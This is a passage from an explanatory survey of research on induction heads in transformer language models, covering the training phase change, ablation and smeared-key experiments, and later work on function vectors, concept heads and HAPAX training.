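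Olsson and colleagues averaged the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. They chose the 50th because a model can usually tell the language and type of document by then, and the 500th because it is near the end. They subtracted the 50th token's loss from the 500th's, which gives a negative number. With the order reversed, a positive difference means the later token is easier to predict. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, since $\exp(0.4)$ is 1.49.

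In each ablation, the group set one head's output to zero and kept every attention pattern as it was in a normal run. Like the earlier test of virtual heads, this method does not measure a head's influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore seem unimportant even if the induction heads depend on it for their keys.

### The phase change

Early in training, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats. It then rose quickly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores jumped at the same time. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They place it between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their main text, but at about 1 to 3 billion for the small models where they describe the training runs. For the large models, it came perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training.

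Unlike the deeper models, the one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much. Earlier research on scaling laws had found that one-layer transformers do not follow the same trend as deeper ones, and the group suggested that the missing induction heads might be the reason.

Several other measurements changed at the same time:

- The training loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster. This is the bump that Chris Olah had noticed in a two-layer model. Most new abilities affect too few tokens to be visible in the average loss, so a visible bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions.
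- Before the phase change, predictions mostly stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text. Afterwards they kept improving.
- The group recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and used a standard statistical method to find the two directions in which these lists of losses varied most. Plotted on those two directions, each model's path through training turned sharply during the phase change, except for the one-layer models.

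Individual predictions also changed in the way induction heads would change them. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The new mistake is useful evidence because a general improvement would not explain it, although the group offered the passage only as an illustration.

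### What the coincidence leaves open

The training schedule is an unlikely cause of the simultaneous changes, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and did not show the sudden change. The group reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, at about 5 billion tokens, after the small models' phase change. It also raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with that phase change. The choice of text is also an unlikely cause, since the models trained only on books went through a similar phase change.

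Olsson and colleagues estimated that over 75% of the final token-loss difference appeared during the phase change. They were cautious about attributing that share to induction heads, partly because they had so few snapshots of the large models that two events could seem simultaneous without being so. The models might also have learned at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together.

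The third reason was that the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens can stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so gaining another 0.4 nats by the 500th probably becomes harder, and new mechanisms may contribute. The argument is therefore stronger for the period just after the phase change than for the end of training.

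Later research gives this last worry some support. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked heads in three public models that use about 1 billion parameters for each token. Of the heads that counted as induction heads either when the circuit formed or at the end of training, only about a third did so at both points. Some strong early heads lost the behaviour, and other heads acquired it later.

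*What Survives the Reset* (2026) studies the same coincidence in new training runs, comparing an ordinary model with models that start from the weights of an already trained "donor". The model with a donor trained on English formed induction heads early. Its advantage in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) peaked at about 30% while only that model had them, and shrank as the ordinary model formed its own. A different donor gave an advantage of about 15% before any model had induction heads, so early gains can also have other causes.

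### The smeared-key experiment

The group's second argument rests on its "smeared key" models, in which each head blends a token's key with the key of the token before it. With $\sigma(\alpha)$ as the learned share of the token's own key, and leaving out the usual scaling, an attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha)\, q_i \cdot k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$$

Suppose a head's query matches a key only when both come from the same token, with a dot product of 5, and all other dot products are 0. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.1, then in "A B C A" the second A gives B a score of 4.5, because B comes right after an A, and gives the first A and itself only 0.5 each. The head can therefore find B without using an earlier layer.

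If induction heads were the main cause of the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should also go through it, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the rise in in-context learning should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. The group published results only for these two sizes and rated them as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

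The one-layer result also shows that, at least in small models, the token-loss difference can rise sharply without composition between heads, because a one-layer model has no earlier heads to combine with. But smeared keys let a head use pairs of neighbouring tokens for any purpose, such as recognising a two-word name, so some of the improvement may not come from induction. Larger models also have more heads available for other kinds of composition, which this experiment did not test.

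### Why the final score hardly varies with size

After the phase change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both had a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats. The result was similar when the group compared other token positions, including the last token of an 8,192-token text.

Large models still predict better at every position. For example, a small model's loss might fall from 4.0 to 3.6 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens while a large model's falls from 2.8 to 2.4. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens of a text, perhaps because they have learned more about the world and need less context. After that, large and small models improve by roughly the same amount. Each further improvement is probably harder for the large model, since it starts from a lower loss. The group had no explanation for why the large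 model's greater ability should offset this difficulty so closely.

The token-loss difference is therefore a limited measure of in-context learning. It clearly separates models with induction heads from models without them, but it doesn't measure whatever makes a large model better than a tiny one at using a prompt.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

Training changes weights in small steps, so a sudden new ability needs an explanation. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied a simpler task in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). A two-layer attention-only model sees two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then sees one of the characters again and must give its label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them.

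At first, the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

The team suspected that several parts of the circuit have to develop together. A simplified version of their toy model has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

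The second expression gives the speed at which training increases $a$. This speed is about 0.01 when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.1, and 0.22 when they are all 0.5, over twenty times as fast. Improving one part barely lowers the loss until the others work, so the loss stays nearly flat and then drops quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the speed is 0.9 at $a = 0.1$ and falls smoothly as $a$ approaches 1, so the loss has no plateau.

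To test this in the transformer, Singh and colleagues forced chosen activations to behave like a finished part of the circuit from the start of training, while the model learned the remaining parts as usual. They call this clamping. They used a model with one active second-layer head:

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 training steps |
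| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The clamping experiments show that copying matters too, though earlier explanations had focused on the previous-token head and the matching step and had generally treated copying as easy. More kinds of characters slowed only the matching step, and more labels slowed only the copying step, but either change delayed the whole circuit.

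The full model had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the others could together reach the same accuracy without it. One head was enough for the task, but training was faster with all eight. The team warned that researchers who remove one head at a time may overlook this redundancy.

Muşat and colleagues worked out the order in which the parts of their simplified two-layer model form. Their proof that training changes only 19 combinations of weights relies on symmetry. If rotating the vectors for the items and labels leaves the training data statistically unchanged, the average weight update must have the same symmetry. A block of a weight matrix can then change only by a multiple of a fixed pattern, so one or two numbers describe the change. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update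 uses the average over all possible data.

When only the three numbers that form the induction head can change, and under some further assumptions about the data, these numbers always emerge in the same order for a text with $N$ pairs of items and labels:

1. The output step comes first, after a time proportional to $N$. Untrained attention averages over the whole text, and this average contains a little of the right label, so the model can already gain something by passing it on.
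2. The matching step comes next, after a time proportional to $N^2$. The untrained first layer gives each label only a weak trace of its item, so the second layer has little to match against.
3. The previous-token step comes last, also after a time proportional to $N^2$. It develops quickly once the other two are in place.

For long texts, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait about four times as long. The order also fits the plateau that Singh and colleagues observed, during which their model gave roughly equal probability to both labels because it could copy labels but not yet find the right one.

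### What determines the timing in language models

These two explanations come from artificial tasks. For ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when prefix-matching scores begin to rise. If the model reads $B$ texts of $C$ tokens before each update of its weights, the number of updates is about

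$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the predicted wait before induction heads form is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of texts shortens the wait to about 2,200 updates but raises the token count to 71 million. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference to the timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, consistent with the similar timing across Anthropic's models.

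The formula helps explain why researchers have reported onsets anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens, but it is probably incomplete. Anthropic's small models were trained on about a million tokens per update, in texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The formula predicts an onset at roughly 0.4 billion tokens for these models, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. One possible reason is that Anthropic increased the learning rate slowly, and the formula has no term for this.

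In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads formed after fewer updates when texts were longer, whereas in the theory of Muşat and colleagues longer texts delay them. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study of an artificial task. Longer texts make the right token harder to find, but in ordinary language they also contain more repeated word pairs and give the model more tokens to learn from at each update. These advantages seem to have outweighed the added difficulty in their experiments. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form at all.

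The team trained 60 small models on artificial text, based on the word-pair statistics of English, to see how much repetition a model needs to form induction heads. They varied how often a token A recurred after an earlier "A B", and how reliably B followed it again. Reliability had more than twice as much influence as frequency. When such recurrences made up 10% of tokens, B had to follow about 37% of the time for a strong induction head to form. When they made up only 1%, B had to follow about 89% of the time.

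Repetition has to be common in the training text, but the jump does not seem to need a sudden supply of special examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training texts contributed most to induction heads and finds them spread evenly over training. Influential texts from earlier or later stages were still effective when the researchers moved them into the period of the jump. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the texts from that period.

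A network may also learn another solution instead of an induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on artificial sequences develop either an induction head or a circuit that memorises the training data, depending partly on which forms faster. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit shifted the point at which networks switched from memorising to induction.

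## Whether induction heads account for in-context learning

The phase change shows that induction heads form when the token-loss difference jumps. Olsson and colleagues suggested that even in large trained transformers, these heads may be responsible for "the actual majority of all in-context learning". They included heads that do more than follow the literal rule of completing "A B ... A" with B. They proposed that large models contain heads that use the same or a similar mechanism to match loosely, completing "A\* B\* ... A" with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. For example, if a text contains the French phrase "le grand chien" and then the English words "the big", such a head matches "big" to "grand", which is followed by "chien", and makes "dog" more likely.

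The group graded its evidence separately for a modest claim, that induction heads produce some in-context learning, and for the claim that they produce most of it:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

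The bottom right cell is the claim that attracted attention, and the group warned that correlational evidence of this kind could have another explanation.

### Removing heads from small models

The strongest evidence came from ablations. In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

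Ablations are easy to interpret in attention-only models. The direct path cannot use earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the sum of the heads' separate contributions to each logit. In models with MLP layers, the contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head can disturb neurons that are merely adjusted to its usual output, which makes the head look more important than it is. A neuron may also be able to get the information it needs from either of two heads, so removing one of them changes little. Olsson and colleagues therefore called the ablations only suggestive about what produces most in-context learning in models with MLP layers.

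Removing a single head of most other kinds made the token-loss difference larger, which looks like an improvement even though the model was damaged. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th. Removing a head that helps with grammar might raise these to 4.3 and 3.8. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.5 because copying from earlier text can make up for some of the lost grammar at the later position. The group also found two heads it could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head changed the predictions much as reversing the phase change would.

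The main obstacle to ablating the large models was the amount of computation required. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters $N$, and each ablation takes computation proportional to $N$, so ablating every head takes computation roughly proportional to $N^{1.33}$. A model with a thousand times as many parameters needs about ten thousand times as much computation.

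### Heads that translate and match patterns

For large models, the group looked for induction heads that did something more impressive than copying. It described three heads in its 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers. Their scores on repeated random tokens were:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
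| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The paper is inconsistent about the third head, which its table places in layer 8 and its text in layer 26.

The researchers tested the translation head on one sentence in English, French and German. As the model read each translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the translation, jumping forwards or backwards where the word order differed. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the right translation, and its copying score was low. The researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output first.

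Chris Olah designed the test for the third head. Each line of an artificial text names a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the combination:

- a month and an animal: 0
- a month and a fruit: 1
- a colour and an animal: 2
- a colour and a fruit: 3

At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also combines a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on lines of the right type. Attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25% there if the four types were equally common.

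Olsson and colleagues offered two reasons why a head that copies random tokens might also perform tasks such as translation. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as copying an English sentence amounts to translating it from English into English. Alternatively, the head may always perform the same operation, but on different inputs. If earlier layers give "dog" and "chien" similar vectors, a head that matches and copies vectors will translate.

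These three heads are good examples of what induction heads can do, but the group picked them out of 1,600 for their interesting behaviour. They do not show how much of the model's in-context learning such heads produce, and the group rated this argument as showing only plausibility.

### From the mechanism to large models

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work and needs no measurement of in-context learning. An induction head treats the earlier text as a set of examples, finds the nearest match and predicts what followed it. Such nearest-neighbour prediction improves as examples accumulate, so a model with these heads should predict later tokens better. The argument applies to any model whose induction heads work this way, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them.

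For a two-layer attention-only model, the group argued by elimination that induction heads contribute most to in-context learning. The only other plausible source was the simpler copying heads, which one-layer models also have without showing a large token-loss difference. The group called this weak evidence. It couldn't reverse-engineer the translation and pattern-matching heads, but supposed that they match on more than the previous token and copy abstract features instead of exact tokens.

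The last argument extends the small-model results to large models, where the phase change had looked much the same. The group asked why, if large models used a different mechanism, none of the measurements showed a change.

But large models also have more heads. Other kinds of head that depend on earlier heads might form during the same phase change, and in a large model these could together matter more than induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative to their claim. The similar token-loss differences are weak evidence against it, since that score barely distinguishes large models from small ones.

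### Implicit gradient descent and the training data

Other researchers proposed different explanations in 2022. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues suggested that a transformer can learn from the examples in its prompt by gradient descent, the method used in training, while its own weights stay fixed. A simple case shows how attention could do this. Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find a weight $w$ such that $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

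$$w x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, $w$ is 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. An attention head without softmax can compute the same sum if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are the $y_i$ and its query is $x_q$.

This account resembles induction in that both combine earlier answers according to how well their inputs match the present one. But an induction head makes a token more likely when it finds that token in the text, whereas the regression example yields 6, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of an internal optimisation algorithm in their models, though they had not designed their experiments to find this particular algorithm.

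Stephanie Chan and colleagues looked instead at the training data and found that in-context learning depends on a skewed distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. This explains why training would favour in-context learning and is compatible with induction heads as the mechanism. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that a model uses the prompt to infer which task or topic from its training applies. In their experiments on artificial data, LSTMs did better than transformers, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends on attention heads. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the artificial data lacked the structure that transformers exploit in ordinary text.

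### Function vectors

In 2023 two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found a mechanism that fits the idea of recognising a task. Certain attention heads produce a compact representation, called a function vector, of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Researchers can extract this vector, add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, and get the model to perform the task.

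Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They followed Todd's method of scoring heads. For the task of naming a country's capital, it works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts with ten correct examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and calculate the head's average output.
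2. Shuffle the answers, so that the prompt might contain "Greece: Beijing", and record the probability of the correct capital for a new country.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer.

For example, if the probability rises from 5% to 9%, the score is 0.04. The average contains what the country–capital prompts have in common, so a head with a high score must carry some information about the task itself.

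In each model, Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads that scored highest as function-vector heads to the 2% that scored highest on prefix matching. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. Function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

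Earlier studies had found that removing induction heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy, but some of those heads might also have been carrying function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations twice. In the first run, they removed between 1% and 20% of heads in order of either induction score or function-vector score. In the second, which they call ablation with exclusion, they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the tasks and tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts each.

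In the first run, removing either kind of head hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. With exclusion, removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, but removing induction heads had little effect. In models above a billion parameters, that effect was about the same as removing random heads. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

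The comparison favors function-vector heads because the method selects them for improving few-shot answers, but selects induction heads by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on others. Still, heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks would probably have some effect on another, so the small contribution of the remaining induction heads is more informative.

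### Why the choice of measure decides the result

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion, this time measuring the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, and got nearly the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this score more than removing function-vector heads. The gap shrank as models grew, and in the smallest models removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

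The two measures differ because they depend on different abilities. Ordinary documents repeat names, phrases and lines of code, so a model that copies well predicts the 500th token much better than the 50th. The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" does not contain the answer, "Cairo", and copying what followed an earlier country gives a wrong capital. The examples show that the task is to name capitals, but the model must supply "Cairo" from what it learned in training.

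Many later readers took Olsson and colleagues' result to be about few-shot learning, the more common meaning of "in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason for the apparent contradiction. They give less weight to the overlap between heads and the small size of the models in earlier ablations.

The two kinds of head may still be linked in how they develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had scored high on induction early in training and then lost that behaviour, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared.

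Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, which some heads abandon once they have learned something better. They also consider that function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because they do more things. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which is evidence against this second possibility. But the stepping-stone idea doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never showed induction. Watching heads during normal training cannot settle whether the later mechanism needs induction to develop first.

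### Copying tokens and copying words

Exact tokens are a poor basis for translation, because a word may be one token in one language and several in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words. They used words such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing".

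The team placed a word split into several tokens, starting with "w" and "ax", after some random tokens and then repeated the random tokens, so that the model was about to predict "w". They took one head's output at that point and inserted it into a run in which the first half of the text was different. A head that copies single tokens should make "w" more likely in that run, while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. The team used the term "concept induction heads" for heads that passed the second test. To measure ordinary token induction, they used random tokens in place of words.

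When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head attends to "window", while a concept induction head attends to "ane". This is because models usually gather the meaning of a whole word in the vector at its last token. Few heads were near the top of both rankings.

The team then ablated the highest-ranked heads of each kind while the model completed lists of ten words. In Llama 2:

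- Without concept heads, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy.
- Without token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but could still translate.
- It could copy lists of English words without either kind, provided the other was intact.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it often paraphrased instead. After the same change, Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". Results for token heads were less clear in Pythia, and the separation was weaker when each word was a single token.

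This supports part of the 2022 claim. Large models do have heads that look up an earlier item and copy its meaning, which is what Olsson and colleagues meant by loose matching. But their argument relied on the same heads also copying literal tokens, since they identified induction heads by how they copied random tokens. In the models Feucht and colleagues studied, most of the heads that mattered most for translation were not the ones that copied tokens. A few heads did attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and in one model, OLMo 2, some concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training. A head like Anthropic's translation head is therefore possible but probably not typical.

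### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning needs the phase change by removing most of the reward for copying. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It trains the model on ordinary text but leaves out of the loss any token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. In "A B C A B", the loss omits the second B because "A B" has already occurred, but includes the second A because "C A" is new. The loss therefore doesn't reward copying where an induction head would help.

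The team trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, they masked 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens masked at random, scored 93.5%, so the reduction came from which tokens were masked rather than how many.

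Earlier attempts to suppress copying had failed because models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered their loss. When the team penalised heads for attending like induction heads, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset every head that began to do induction, a smaller model ended up with three times as many induction heads.

The team tested both models on 34 "abstractive" tasks, whose answers a model has to generate and not extract from the question, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. The team therefore ran each test again without any example that shared the correct answer. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

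| Type of task (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
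| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The two models had similar overall scores on the ordinary test, 20.6% and 19.5%. When the answer was excluded, HAPAX scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%, and both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

The second comparison probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. Suppose a task has only two labels, "positive" and "negative", and the correct answer is "positive". If the test excludes that answer from the examples, all five are labeled "negative", and a sensible reader might answer "negative" too. A model that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage here that is unrelated to understanding the task. Translation and word-form tasks give a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely recur and excluding them changes almost nothing. HAPAX was better on both, though neither model could translate more than about 6% of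 the words.

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly, but in the HAPAX model only one did, and it took 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Function-vector and concept heads still formed, and removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy on the abstractive tasks.

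HAPAX also shows that learning to copy explains much of the phase change in the token-loss difference. The ordinary model's score jumped early in training as usual, while the HAPAX model's got worse. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. Copying could help to predict nearly a third of the tokens in the training text, so learning to copy changes the average considerably.

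### How far the HAPAX result goes

The main result comes from one training run of each kind. Two further pairs of runs, with different random seeds, hardware and numerical precision, showed the same general pattern. A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models did too. In that pair, HAPAX scored 25.2% and the other model 23.0%. With the answer excluded, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%. These models are still small by current standards, and the tests may miss kinds of in-context learning that only larger models can do.

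HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. By the end of training, the billion-parameter model continued random sequences about a third as often as the ordinary one, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. A stricter version also masked tokens that completed a pair merely similar to an earlier one (52.5% of all tokens). This version copied even less, but its accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. Şahin and colleagues point out that masking so much text probably also keeps the model from learning useful things besides copying. Still, the result is consistent with loose matching helping somewhat on these tasks.

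HAPAX shows that few-shot learning can develop with few induction heads, but a model trained normally may still rely on them. Consistent with this, removing the two strongest previous-token heads in the HAPAX experiments brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually. However, previous-token heads do more than supply the induction circuit. They also help join the parts of a split word, for example, so this result does not show that induction itself was essential. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, which tested ordinary models directly, suggest that it was not.

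### From copying to combining rules

In most few-shot tests, a model can get the right answer in more than one way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and following the rule give different answers. A prompt defines endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It gives three examples, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings of the closest example answers "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training.

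The team compared the probabilities $p_c$ of the copied answer and $p_r$ of the answer that follows the rule:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of this combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Model size did not determine which answer a model favored. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied, while a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters followed the rule.

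Snapshots of OLMo 2 show that the second ability can come long after induction heads, which usually form within the first few billion tokens of training. The team blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time to find out which part controlled the answer. Early in training, the ending in the closest example mattered more than the word "many" in the question. This reversed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model did not beat chance at choosing among four answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the right form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

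Disabling the heads that most favoured the copied answer made that answer less likely but did not make the model give the right one. In a smaller model, the team trained such heads to stop attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Further training on synthetic documents worked much better. When documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them made up 3% of that training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from copying to following the rule within 50 million tokens.

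This is one artificial task, and Yang and colleagues did not attribute the copying to induction heads in particular. No set of five heads accounted for most of the copying. Still, their results count against the idea that a model acquires in-context learning all at once during the phase change. They also show that a model can copy well from its prompt for most of its training and still be unable to combine two rules given in the prompt.

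### Which version of the claim survives

The claim holds up best for small attention-only models, where the evidence was strongest in 2022. Induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference in those models, and no later experiment described here contradicts that. For larger models, HAPAX makes it likely that learning to copy causes most of the jump in this score. None of these studies measured how much of a large model's final score comes from induction heads, and extrapolating from small models is risky because Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads' advantage shrinks as models get larger.

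The claim that induction heads account for in-context learning has mostly failed for few-shot learning. In models above a billion parameters, heads that meet the 2022 definition contribute little to few-shot accuracy unless they also carry function vectors, and a model can learn many few-shot tasks with far fewer induction heads. They may still help few-shot abilities develop in normal training, but HAPAX is good evidence that a sudden burst of induction heads is not required.

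The version of the claim that includes heads with a "similar" mechanism is the hardest to judge. Concept induction heads fit that description well, because they find an earlier item and copy it. Function-vector heads fit it less well, because they add information about the task to the residual stream, which can lead to an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. If every head that uses earlier examples counted as similar, induction heads would explain in-context learning by definition, and experiments could not test the claim.

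## How the papers were received and used

Most of the experiments that weakened the broad claim about in-context learning date from 2025 or later, but at least one reader doubted it before the second paper came out. The videos Anthropic released with the first paper in December 2021 already described the phase change. A reader who had watched all of them wrote on the Alignment Forum that this was the most exciting progress in interpretability since the Distill thread.

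The same reader found it hard to believe that large models gained no more from context than small ones after the phase change, since large models seemed to do much more interesting things with a prompt. The reader also did not see how such simple heads could combine to produce those abilities. Later research found that in most models the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy depend largely on different heads, which supports this doubt. The reader also wondered whether induction heads explain why language models get stuck repeating themselves.

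In the comments, another reader called the work "head-and-shoulders, the best language model interpretability work to date". A third suggested using the findings to design more interpretable models, with fixed "slots" for roles such as subject and verb. An Anthropic researcher replied that a second paper was coming.

The second paper also reached university researchers the day it came out, 8 March 2022, when Pope (2022) invited a reading group at Oregon State University to discuss it that Friday. He described the paper as arguing that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a simpler claim than the graded one Olsson and colleagues had made. He also pointed out that they had found no evidence of an internal optimisation algorithm, a possibility that worried safety researchers.

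In February 2023, TW123 and Dan H (2023), in *[MLSN #8]*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for machine-learning researchers, illustrated mechanistic interpretability with newer work on a different circuit, which GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Induction heads later became a standard topic at academic conferences. In 2024, Singh and colleagues called the evidence that the heads exist "robust", but said only that they "may be critical" for in-context learning.

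### Comments instead of peer review

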